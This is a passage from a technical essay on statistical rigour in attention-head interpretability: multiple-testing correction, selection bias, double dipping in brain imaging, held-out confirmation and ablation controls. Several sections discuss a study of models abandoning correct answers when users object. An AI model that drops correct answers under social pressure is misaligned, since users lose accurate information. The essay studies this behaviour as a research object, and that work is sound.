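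The result for the first layer is implausible as evidence about the model's decision, because these heads work directly on the representations of individual tokens, before any other processing. They can, however, respond to the wording of the objection. Each of the study's 1,499 pairs matched a change of answer with a refusal to change on the same question. Because each question had only one exchange for each kind of objection, the two always followed different kinds of objection.

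The kinds of objection also differed in how often they changed the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the simple objection changed the answer on 49 questions where the emotional one did not, and the reverse happened on only 15. A head that merely distinguishes "Are you sure?" from an expression of disappointment would therefore predict the outcome better than chance. Shuffling the outcomes also breaks this link between wording and outcome, as in the earlier example of prompt length, so both the per-head cut-offs and the max-statistic cut-off are too low. The 12 surviving heads in Qwen2.5-7B have passed a strict test of whether they are related to the outcome, but that relation could still be due to the wording of the objection.

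Aamir and Adil acknowledge this limit on the counts. They also write that the first-layer shares follow the strength of the imbalance between kinds of objection. This is doubtful, because Qwen2.5-14B has almost the same imbalance as Qwen2.5-7B but less than half the share.

As a check, the researchers looked for a pattern shared across questions within each kind of objection. In the residual stream, the patterns for different kinds all pointed in broadly similar directions, which suggests that the signal there is not just wording. They did not report this check for individual heads. A new study could settle the matter by using several wordings of the same kind of objection on each question and shuffling only among those wordings.

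#### A cut-off that rejected the best head

The per-head cut-offs caused a second problem. Before collecting data, Aamir and Adil had committed to a rule that the best head must score at least 0.70 and pass both the max-statistic cut-off and its own cut-off. The best head in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.840, which met the first two requirements but fell below its own cut-off of 0.924, so the model failed under the rule.

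A cut-off for a single head should normally be lower than one that allows for 784 heads, but in Qwen2.5-7B it was higher for 150 heads. Aamir and Adil explain this by heavy tails, meaning that the shuffled scores contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would. Extreme values inflate the standard deviation, so a cut-off two standard deviations above the average can be so high that hardly any score can reach it. Aamir and Adil ruled out that these heads were nearly inactive, because the best head's output was about twice as large as the median head's.

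Heavy tails may not be the whole explanation. A cut-off of 0.924 implies a standard deviation of about 0.21 if the shuffled scores average 0.5. Yet in 95% of shuffles, no head in the model scored above 0.821, and no score can exceed one, so rare high values alone could not produce that spread. Many low values, or broadly distributed scores that rise and fall together across heads, would explain it better.

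In each case, a researcher can instead use a percentile of the shuffled scores, which doesn't assume a particular distribution. Aamir and Adil recommend dropping the per-head cut-off when scanning many heads and keeping the max-statistic one. The best heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B pass the max-statistic cut-off, as does the marginal one in Qwen2.5-3B. Their main conclusion, that the heads carry a clear signal only in models whose residual stream also carries one, holds with or without the per-head cut-off.

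### Wrong nulls and tiny effects

Correction makes p-values stricter, but it can't fix p-values that test the wrong null hypothesis. Saha Roy's first score measured how closely a head's output pointed in a direction chosen in advance. In 800 trials with no real signal, Benjamini–Hochberg at a false discovery rate of 10% flagged at least one head every time. It should have done so in at most about 80 trials, because with no real signal the false discovery rate is the chance of flagging any head. Every head has its own stable alignment with any fixed direction, so the null hypothesis of no alignment was false for reasons unrelated to the feature, and Saha Roy abandoned the score.

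The replacement, which measures how much the model's preference falls without a head, had a similar problem at first. Saha Roy applied it to random positions in the model's reasoning where the model was not choosing a code, and substituted a random letter for the chosen one. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% still flagged 591 of the 1,600 heads, 309 with positive effects and 282 with negative ones. Some heads sharpen or flatten the model's preferences among letters wherever they act. These effects are real, so more data would only lower their p-values.

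Saha Roy then subtracted each head's average effect at the random positions from its effect at real decisions. No head passed when Saha Roy tested one half of the random positions against the other in this way, so the test gives no false positives when the two sets of positions are alike. But real decisions differ from the random positions because the model usually has a strong preference for the letter it writes and a strong preference against a random letter. A head that sharpens preferences would raise the preference for the written letter and lower the preference for the random one, so subtraction would add the sizes of the two effects instead of cancelling them. Before subtraction, the heads' effects at real decisions had a correlation of −0.24 with their effects at the random positions, which is weak evidence that this happened for some heads.

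Even with a suitable null, a significant effect may be too small to matter. After the subtraction, 429 heads had a significantly positive effect on the choice of a code's first letter and 546 had a significantly negative one, together 61% of the model's heads. But 92 heads, fewer than 6%, accounted for 80% of the total effect among heads above the noise level. Reporting that 27% of heads support the choice of the first letter would summarize the tests correctly but give readers a poor idea of how the model makes the choice.

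When nearly every head differs from the null, correction may remove hardly any of them. *Gathered, Not Admitted* calls the correction uninformative because 94 of the 96 heads passed at a false discovery rate of 5%. The census of video models had a similar problem, since correction alone kept at least half of the heads in its four main runs. In such cases, the reported percentage depends on how large an effect the researcher requires.

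## Keeping the choice of rule apart from the test

Corrections for multiple testing account for the number of heads in a model, but not for the number of rules the researcher tried before settling on one. Suppose a researcher has three versions of an induction score, computed on random tokens, ordinary sentences and computer code, and each version flags 5% of the heads that lack the feature. The researcher counts every head that passes on any of the three. If the versions are independent, a head without the feature fails all three with a probability of 0.95³, or 86%, so the false positive rate is 14%. In a model with 1,024 heads and no induction heads, the researcher would report about 146 induction heads, compared with about 51 using a single version.

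Versions of the same score are usually correlated, which makes the problem smaller. If the scores are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the rate is 12%, or 121 heads.

The researcher might instead apply one version to all heads, but choose the version that flags the most heads. If the heads are independent, this raises the expected count only from 51 to 57, because chance differences largely cancel out over 1,024 heads. If the 32 heads in each layer always score alike, the counts vary much more, and the highest of the three counts is 85 on average.

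### Choices made after seeing the scores

Researchers can change most parts of a sweep after they have seen the scores, and each change may look reasonable.

| Choice | How it can raise the reported share |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Replacing a set of prompts on which few heads scored well |
| Version of the score | Switching to the version that separates the heads most clearly |
| Range of frequencies or layers | Reporting the best-fitting frequency, or only the layers where most heads passed |
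| Cut-off | Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.45 because several heads scored 0.48 |
| Exclusions | Dropping 200 "inactive" heads, so that 51 flagged heads are 6.2% of 824 instead of 5.0% of 1,024 |

In the calendar example, choosing the best of five frequencies raised the false positive rate from 4.4% to 22%.

A Bonferroni correction over 1,024 heads keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% for one rule. With three independent rules, the chance rises to about 14%. The researcher could divide the error rate by 3,072 instead of 1,024, but this requires knowing how many rules were in play, which often nobody knows. A researcher who gets a clear result from the first set of prompts never tries a second, so the number of rules depends on the data. All of this can happen without any intention to mislead. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, a review of research on brain responses,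 describes how researchers alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they lose track of which came first.

### Why the top heads look better than they are

Selection also inflates the scores of the highest-scoring heads. Suppose 1,000 heads have no effect on a behaviour, and the researcher measures each effect with a standard error of 0.05. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top head has an expected measured effect of about 0.16. The top ten average about 0.13. If the researcher measures these heads again on new prompts, the expected result for each is zero.

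Choosing the top head overstates real effects too. If the true effects also vary between heads, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around zero, the top head's measured effect is expected to be 0.23. Half the variance in the measurements is noise, so that effect is expected to fall by half on new prompts, to about 0.11.

In the earlier example of noisy scores, 81 of 1,024 heads passed the cut-off. If the researcher measured all heads again on new prompts, only about 24 of the 81 would pass a second time. About 57 other heads would replace those that dropped out, so the flagged share would again be about 7.9%, even though most of the flagged heads would be different.

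The 81 heads would average 0.56 on the first prompts and 0.43 on the new ones. If the researcher had fine-tuned the model in between, this drop would look like an effect of the training. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* (2019) describes the same mistake with neurons, where researchers group them by their activity before a treatment and then find that the quiet ones became more active.

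### Circular analysis in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued publicly about these errors in 2009. A functional MRI scan measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers commonly selected the voxels that responded to something and then analysed them further. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed the effects of using the same data for both steps, which is called double dipping.

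In one example, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects. In one task they judged whether the object was animate, and in another whether it was pleasant. The team used all the data to select voxels that differed between any two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

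The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. The team had selected voxels using all the data before splitting it, which favored voxels that happened to behave consistently in both halves. When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by choosing heads on all prompts and then dividing the prompts into training and test sets.

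A second example shows that correcting for multiple tests doesn't prevent the error. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction, and then compared A with B in the voxels they had found. The second test should have been significant at the 5% level in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it was significant in 20, because voxels in which noise had raised the signal during A were more likely to be selected.

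The team checked all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, or 42%, and couldn't tell in another 20. They did not conclude that the main claims were wrong, because the distortion may be small and those claims may rest on other results.

#### Correlations that were too high

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from results that looked impossible. Some studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. Measurement error limits how high an observed correlation should be:

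observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Vul and colleagues estimated the reliability of personality scales at no more than about 0.8 and of brain activity measures at about 0.7. Even a perfect relationship should therefore show up as a correlation of about 0.75. They asked the researchers behind 55 papers how the correlations had been computed, and 53 answered. In 28 of the studies, the researchers had selected voxels whose activity correlated with the trait and then reported the correlation from the same data.

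Vul and colleagues illustrated the problem by correlating the temperature at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They kept the stocks with the strongest correlations, which averaged −0.87. That average is no reason to expect the temperature to predict those stocks' prices the following week.

The paper drew several replies. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), defended searching the whole brain as a valid one-step method for finding regions related to a trait. They argued that the reported correlations merely described the result of that step. Nichols and Poline, in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and its main points already familiar.

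In *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* (2009), Vul and colleagues answered that none of the critics disputed the inflation itself. They also quoted papers that did treat the correlations as measures of strength, including one that compared the 74% of variance that brain activity supposedly explained with the 16% that a questionnaire explained. They knew of one reanalysis with separate data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the variance explained from 66% to 31%.

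The two sides were partly answering different questions. A corrected search can establish that a relationship exists, even though the same data exaggerate its size. Similarly, a max-statistic correction can justify the claim that an attention head responds to a feature, but the head's score on those prompts still overestimates how strongly it responds.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and researchers test ten brain regions, chosen in advance, in 20 people. At a cut-off of p < 0.005, a region needs an observed correlation of at least 0.6 to pass, and each has only a 13% chance of doing so. The regions that pass have an average observed correlation of 0.69. Reporting only these regions has the same effect as using the same data to choose regions and to measure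 their correlations.

This matters when researchers confirm heads on new prompts. If they select eight heads, the average of all eight on the new prompts is an unbiased estimate, but the average of only the five that pass again is too high.

### Separate data for development, selection and confirmation

The most reliable remedy is to divide the prompts into development, selection and confirmation sets before looking at any scores. The researcher tries out scores, cut-offs and exclusions freely on the development set, applies the finished rule to the selection set to choose the heads, and measures the chosen heads on the confirmation set. The confirmation set can serve as a fair test only once, because a researcher who changes the rule after a disappointing result and tries again is using it as a second development set.

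Vul and colleagues recommended a simpler approach, splitting the data in half. Halving the data raises the noise in each measurement by a factor of √2, but the researcher no longer needs to correct the final test for thousands of voxels. Similarly, a researcher who selects eight attention heads and tests each one on new prompts has to correct for eight tests instead of 1,024.

The sets must also be independent. If a researcher generates 1,000 prompts from ten templates and divides them at random, every template will appear in every set. A head that responds to the wording of one template will then pass the confirmation too. To prevent this, the researcher should assign whole templates, names or documents to each set. When prompts are scarce, the researcher can use cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the data each time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the researcher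 must then repeat the selection for each held-out part.

#### Eight heads confirmed on new prompts

Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, selected and confirmed heads in Qwen2.5-7B in this way. The task was a lookup. A prompt gives three pairs, such as A red, B blue and C green, and later repeats B. Erramilli measured how strongly the model favoured "blue" over the two other colours. The procedure had four steps, and each used its own prompts where it needed new measurements:

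1. Rank all 784 heads by their attention to the correct value, compared with the two wrong ones.
2. Replace the output of each of the top 32 heads with its average, one head at a time, and measure how far the model's preference for the correct value falls.
3. Select heads by the lower end of the uncertainty range for this effect, with at most two heads per layer. This gave eight heads in six layers.
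4. Replace the outputs of all eight together on 256 new prompts, and compare the result with eight control heads.

Using the lower end of the range in the third step reduces the selection bias, because a head with a large but uncertain effect ranks lower. Each control head shared a layer, keys and values with a selected head, but had a low induction score. Erramilli matched the controls without looking at their effects on the model.

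On the new prompts, the model's preference fell by 3.454 logits without the selected heads and by 0.170 without the controls. (A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token.) The 95% interval for the difference was 3.053 to 3.520. Setting the outputs to zero gave a similar contrast, with drops of 4.080 and 0.528.

This is strong evidence that the eight heads matter as a group for this task, but it doesn't show that each one does, because one or two could contribute nothing without changing the total much. It also doesn't show that lookup heads make up 1% of the model's 784 heads. Erramilli never tested 752 of them by intervention, and the limit of two per layer could have excluded others that matter. The controls had low scores, so we also learn little from the comparison about the other 24 heads in the top 32.

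### A rule fixed in writing

Separate data protect against overfitting only if the researcher fixes the rule before opening the confirmation set. Preregistration, which means writing the rule down beforehand, lets readers check this. A useful record for a sweep includes the prompts, the scoring formula, the heads and layers included, the null distribution, the cut-off, the exclusions, and which result would count as a failure.

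Erramilli's first version of the lookup experiment used such a rule, requiring the model to choose the correct value on 95% of prompts. Qwen did so on 92.97%, so the run stopped before Erramilli had seen any attention scores or effects of removing heads. The second version kept the 95% requirement but included only prompts on which the model already preferred the correct value by a clear margin. Of 3,072 new prompts, 85% qualified. Because Erramilli set this exclusion before measuring any heads, it couldn't favour particular heads, but it limits the result to prompts the model can already solve.

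Erramilli recorded the rule in a private, dated code repository and notes that this is not an independent preregistration. Readers have to trust that Erramilli kept no other private records with different rules. A public registry would remove most of that doubt.

A threshold fixed in advance can still test nothing. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds for a complete description of a small transformer that checks nested brackets. The description missed the threshold for matching the model's outputs, with an error 1.74 times the permitted size, and McCann reported the miss. It met the other three but could hardly have failed them. McCann had built it from the model's own weights, so the weights matched by construction, and the two tests of predicted effects compared mathematically equal quantities. The tests became informative only on separately trained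 copies of the model, where the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.52 to 0.69, far below the required 0.99.

A written rule may turn out to be poor, as when a rule required Aamir and Adil to reject the best head in Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers can then report the failure, explain what was wrong with the rule, and test a revised version on new data. In the video census, Ha and colleagues partly separated the choice of rule from the test by developing their rule on one model size and then applying it unchanged to others.

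### Repeating the whole selection on shuffled data

A researcher who has no new data can extend the max-statistic correction to cover the choices they made. On each shuffled dataset, they apply every combination of score, range, cut-off and exclusion that they tried on the real data, and record the result they would have reported, such as the highest count. They then compare the real result with the recorded ones.

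This accounts for correlations between the versions automatically. But it works only for choices the researcher can write as code. If they dropped some prompts because the plots looked odd, a program can't repeat that decision on 1,000 shuffled datasets.

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) uses shuffles to allow for some of these choices. Bektursun scored 192 heads in six layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B on how much each attends to matching words in 95 English sentences. Separately, Bektursun connected the same layers to four non-language tasks, such as copying bit strings and adding binary numbers, and removed each head in turn to see how much performance fell.

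Four heads that were among the two most important for some task ranked 4th, 19th, 29th and 31st on the English score. All four were therefore among the top 38, which was the number of heads above a cut-off fixed in advance. The probability that four random heads would all be in the top 38 of 192 is

(38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) = 0.0013

Bektursun then asked how often shuffled scores would do as well if the researcher could also choose among three scores and three list lengths.

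| What the researcher could choose | p-value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0013 |
| The best of three scores | 0.0013 |
| The best of three list lengths (30, 38 or 50) | 0.0037 |
| Both | 0.0133 |

Allowing for both choices makes the p-value ten times as large, though it stays below 0.05. The second row looks wrong, because choosing among three unrelated scores should roughly triple the probability, to 0.004. The last row does show such an increase, since the exact probability for a list of 50 is 0.0042, and three times that is 0.0126. For the second row, Bektursun may have ranked the heads once by their highest score instead of trying the three scores separately.

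The shuffles also don't account for the choice of which heads to count. A fifth head was the second most important for one of the tasks, but it ranked 114th on the English score and is not among the four. In shuffled data, any one of the five could be the exception, so the fair comparison is how often at least four of the five are on the list. Bektursun puts this probability at 0.006, with the score and the list length fixed. If the researcher could also choose among three unrelated scores and lists of up to 50 heads, the probability would be about 0.05, which would make the overlap only borderline evidence.

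Three of the four heads are also in the same layer. If heads in that layer tend to have high English scores, shuffling across all six layers makes the overlap look more surprising than it is. Shuffling within layers, as Bayram did for retrieval heads, would test this.

### What new prompts can't test

Testing on new prompts shows whether a head behaves the same way on other text. This is the right test for a claim about particular heads, such as Erramilli's eight. It can also support a claim about the percentage of heads in one model, if the researcher knows the rule's error rates. Without those rates, repeating the sweep on new prompts can reproduce the error, as with the 7.9% above.

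Many papers make a claim about language models in general, for example that about 5% of their heads do retrieval. The sample size for such a claim is the number of models tested, so a sweep over 1,024 heads and 100,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B has a sample size of one, however precise the percentage is. More prompts would reduce the measurement error for that model but would not show how much the share varies between models.

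Researchers can use new training runs to test whether a percentage depends on the random starting point, and new models to test whether it also depends on size, design and training data. The percentage can vary a lot even between runs, as it did in the video census. The researcher should apply the rule to the new models without adjusting it, because tuning the cut-off separately for each model can make the percentages agree. Closely related models provide weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, most of the weights in five fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B are nearly identical, so the copies would probably give similar percentages for that reason alone.

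### Free exploration and conventional cut-offs

If researchers had to fix every detail before looking at the data, they could find only what they had already thought of. Luger and colleagues found the head that matches rhymes by browsing, and no preregistered induction score would have picked it out. Kriegeskorte and colleagues explicitly allow any amount of exploration in one part of the data, as long as the other part stays untouched.

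Exploration alone can justify testing a head, and the examples can show what the head might be doing. If the result is confirmed on new prompts, exploration can also support the claim that at least one such head exists. It can't support an estimate of the percentage of such heads, because the researcher looked harder in some places than in others and stopped after finding something interesting.

A researcher who adopts a conventional cut-off, such as 0.1 for retrieval heads, has no opportunity to tune it. If the score and prompts are also standard, a claim such as "twice as many heads score above 0.1 in this model as in that one" needs no further justification of the cut-off.

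But a convention doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. Vul and colleagues found that many brain-imaging papers accepted any cluster of at least ten voxels with p-values below 0.005. One of these papers put the probability of a false positive at less than one in a million per voxel. When Vul and colleagues simulated noise with that paper's scanner settings, nearly every run produced a cluster that passed. Keeping the overall false positive rate at 5% would have required a cluster of at least 41 voxels. The paper's figure apparently came from simulations of a single flat slice with less smoothing, and later papers repeated the cut-off. Researchers who use a conventional cut-off for attention heads likewise need a null distribution for each new score, model and set of prompts before they can treat the share of heads above it as an estimate of prevalence.

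## Testing flagged heads by intervention

A head can keep its high score on new prompts and still have no influence on what the model writes. To test for this influence, researchers ablate the head, which means removing or replacing its output, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Ablation can show that a cut-off is too low, if ablating many of the flagged heads makes no difference, or too high, if ablating heads below it also changes the behaviour. The results can mislead, depending on what replaces the output, which heads serve as controls and how many heads the researchers ablate at once.

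### What to put in place of a head's output

A head's output on a prompt x consists of an average, μ, and a part that varies with the prompt, δ:

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both the head's mean output μ and the deviation δ from it, while mean ablation replaces the output with μ and so removes only δ, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, later layers may rely on that vector, so zeroing the head can do a lot of damage even if it carries no information about the text. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives this reason for using mean ablation on a small model trained to continue number sequences. Replacing the first-layer heads' outputs with their averages raised the model's mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so these outputs apparently depended little on the input.

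Mean ablation can also fail. If every prompt used for the average contains a repeated word, the average output of a head that detects repetition includes its repetition signal, so mean ablation doesn't remove it. The researcher should therefore average over prompts with and without the feature. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also considers resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on another randomly chosen prompt, and optimal ablation, which replaces it with the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

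Zeroing can be a much stronger intervention than it looks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how models judge statements true or false, using pairs of prompts that differ in one fact. They express any replacement value v as a dose:

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the activations on the two prompts, and Δ is the activation on the opposite prompt minus the activation on the original. A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 replaces the activation with the one from the opposite prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 4, gives a dose of 0. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −4, which is four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value. The damage would then come from an exaggerated "false" signal rather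 than the absence of a signal.

A coding error can also cause the wrong part of the model to be ablated. An attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removes part of every head's output. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with those measured correctly, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

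### Controls matched in number, layer and output size

Removing any large set of heads may harm a model, so researchers compare flagged heads with an equal number of other heads. These controls should come from the same layers, because some layers matter more than others regardless of what their heads do. *Thought Anchors* (2025) matched its controls layer by layer when it ablated up to 512 heads that focus on particular sentences in a model's reasoning. But in some late layers, more than half the heads were flagged, leaving too few others to serve as controls. If 60% of a layer's heads are flagged, a control set of the same size has to include a third of the flagged heads, so the comparison understates how much flagged heads differ from the rest.

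One random control set is not enough for judging flagged heads. *Inherited Heads* (2026) drew five random sets of 29 heads, matched by layer, in the audio model Ultravox and measured how accurately the model could be steered through each. Accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 65%, so with only one set, the reported difference from the flagged heads would have depended heavily on which set was drawn.

Removing a head that writes large vectors can do more damage, whatever the head's function. Bektursun tested this in a single layer of Gemma 4 31B that had been connected to a simulated robot task. Zeroing a head with a high score for matching English words cut the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while zeroing a low-scoring control head cut it to 46.7%. The first drop is 3.2 times the second, but the control's drop was smaller than most, and the average over the layer's 32 heads was 25.9 points. Zeroing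 the high-scoring head did only 1.2 times as much damage as zeroing a control head with output weights of similar size. Within the layer, zeroing heads with higher English scores tended to do less damage, so the score was a poor predictor of which heads mattered for the task.

Even a well-controlled effect doesn't show that a head has the feature. Huang gave GPT-2 small four random words, then the first three again, and measured the log-probability of the fourth. Intervening on the five heads with the largest individual effects on half of the examples lowered it by an average of 0.412 on the other half, which cuts the word's probability by about a third. None of 1,000 layer-matched control sets had nearly as large an effect. Yet three of the five heads are in the first layer, where a head can't do induction because induction needs information that an earlier head has moved. Intervening on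 the five heads also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems by about 0.27. Most of the effect was therefore not specific to copying, and in a larger run the difference between the effects on copying and addition was no greater than chance could explain.

### Bayram's knockouts

Bayram zeroed all the flagged retrieval heads at once and asked the model for a five-character passphrase hidden in texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

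| Model | Heads zeroed | Recall before | Without retrieval heads | Without as many random other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

This is strong evidence that the flagged sets include heads the models need for this task. The control sets match the flagged sets in number of heads, but not in layer or output size. However, in a milder experiment on OLMo-2 that altered only part of each head, layer-matched controls also left recall at 1.00, so layer alone probably doesn't explain the result. Recall is a coarse measure, because a model that becomes much less confident can still produce the right passphrase.

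The knockout doesn't show that all 87 heads retrieve. If 20 of them did all the copying and the other 67 only attended to the passphrase, zeroing all 87 would still bring recall to 0.00, but retrieval heads would make up 2.0% of the model instead of 8.5%. A longer list made with a lower cut-off would pass the same test, as long as it contained those 20 heads.

Qwen2.5 still recalled 58% of the passphrases without any of its flagged heads. Either some heads below the cut-off also retrieve, in which case the count is too low, or heads that don't normally retrieve took over.

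### When other heads compensate

Testing the 87 heads by removing them one at a time can miss some that matter. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, three heads help the model produce the name "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

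Single-head ablation barely distinguishes these backups from irrelevant heads. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by it, a backup outranked a random other head only 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they instead ranked heads by how much each head's effect increased after removing the three main heads, the figure rose to 94%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 40%, so the backups don't simply become important in any damaged model.

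Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the backups don't switch on at all. They describe a component's contribution to the answer as a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × dose

A component with a negative γ pushes against the main signal even in the intact model, and pushes less when the researcher removes that signal. Seven of the ten testable heads in the same GPT-2 circuit fit the line, all with negative γ. Under either explanation, the effect of removing a main head understates its importance. But the explanations can lead to different counts, because a head that normally works against the answer hardly qualifies as one that writes it. A researcher who reports a share of heads therefore has to say whether it includes backup heads.

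#### Why altering 30% of the flagged heads looked harmless

Bayram found redundancy among retrieval heads when testing which parts of a head matter. Models encode position by rotating pairs of dimensions in each query and key at different speeds. The slowest-rotating dimensions can distinguish distant positions, and Bayram zeroed the slowest eighth. Zeroing them in any one of the top 30 OLMo-2 heads did not change recall, but zeroing them in all 30 at once lowered it from 1.00 to 0.885.

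In two other models, Bayram varied how many flagged heads to alter, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The last column compares recall with recall after zeroing the same number of fast-rotating dimensions.

| Model | Heads altered | Share of flagged heads | Difference in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30 | 30% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51 | 50% | −0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 101 | 100% | −0.975 |
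| Mistral-7B | 30 | 31% | −0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 62% | −0.225 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 100% | −0.69 |

A researcher who stopped at the 30 highest-scoring heads would have found almost no effect in either model. Recall can stay high until too few heads are left to do the job, so the sharp drop between 30 and 51 heads in Qwen2.5-14B doesn't mean that the 21 added heads matter more than the first 30.

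The Mistral figures need more caution. When Bayram altered half of the flagged heads in Mistral, recall fell by 0.14 in one run and 0.205 in another. Altering unflagged heads in the same layers, as a control, reduced recall to 0.00 and 0.585, so the controls mattered more than the flagged heads. Bayram then selected heads with the stricter copying score. Altering half of those eliminated recall, while altering the controls had no effect. Of all the heads on either list, only 36% were on both. Altering all 97 heads flagged at first lowered recall by 0.69, which alone would have seemed to confirm that they were retrieval heads, although many were probably the wrong ones.

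### Three ablations and a cut-off of 0.70

If higher scores reliably meant larger effects, ablations could show where to put a cut-off. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* comes close to testing this, although it ablated directions in the residual stream rather than heads. For each model, Aamir and Adil took the direction that best predicted whether the model would give up a correct answer and removed it at every layer. They used the same minimum score as in their scan of heads, 0.70.

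| Model | Score | Cut-off from shuffled labels | Answers given up before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions scored above their shuffled nulls, but only removing the last one clearly changed behaviour. A significant score therefore doesn't show that the model uses what the score measures. Aamir and Adil also conclude that the margin above 0.70 predicts whether a direction has an effect, though they decline to generalise a number from three models.

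Three results are weak evidence for where to set the cut-off. If scores and effects were unrelated and only one ablation worked, it would be the one with the highest score a third of the time. The measured effects in the two Qwen models differ by 2.7 points, with an uncertainty of about five points either way, so the true effects may be the same. Taken at face value, the results would put the cut-off between 0.710 and 0.778, above the 0.70 that Aamir and Adil chose. Each score also comes from a different model, so differences between the models, rather than the scores, could explain why only one ablation worked.

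The paper treats the Qwen2.5-1.5B result as a negative control, but removing an unrelated direction from Qwen2.5-7B would have been a better one. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 0.720 and should show no effect if the pattern holds, but its ablation was postponed to stay within budget. A more informative test would take one model and remove many directions or heads with different scores.

### How many heads are inactive?

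Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, used ablation to choose the cut-off itself. A head with nothing to contribute still has to attend somewhere, and many such heads attend to the first token, whose value vector is often close to zero, which makes the head's output close to zero as well. Earlier studies therefore counted heads with high attention to the first token as inactive. But a head can also produce almost nothing by attending to several tokens with small value vectors. The team compared six scores:

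| Score | A head counts as inactive if |
|---|---|
| First-token attention | it attends strongly to the first token on average |
| Entropy | it concentrates its attention on few tokens |
| First value vector | the first token's value vector is short |
| Average value vector | its value vectors are short on average |
| Last output | its output at the last token is small |
| Average output | its output is small on average over all tokens |

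Each score also has a relative version, which is the score divided by the layer's average, for a total of 12 scores. For example, with a cut-off of 0.1 on the relative version of average output, a head is inactive if its average output is less than a tenth of its layer's average.

The team chose cut-offs for each score that would flag up to about 30% of heads. They then ran 14 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and zeroed the heads flagged on each question. The estimated share of inactive heads is the largest share they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. They repeated this on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge.

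| Model | MMLU, first-token attention | MMLU, best other score | PIQA, first-token attention | PIQA, best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% | 31.3% | 25.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% | 20.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% | 10.0% | 21.4% |

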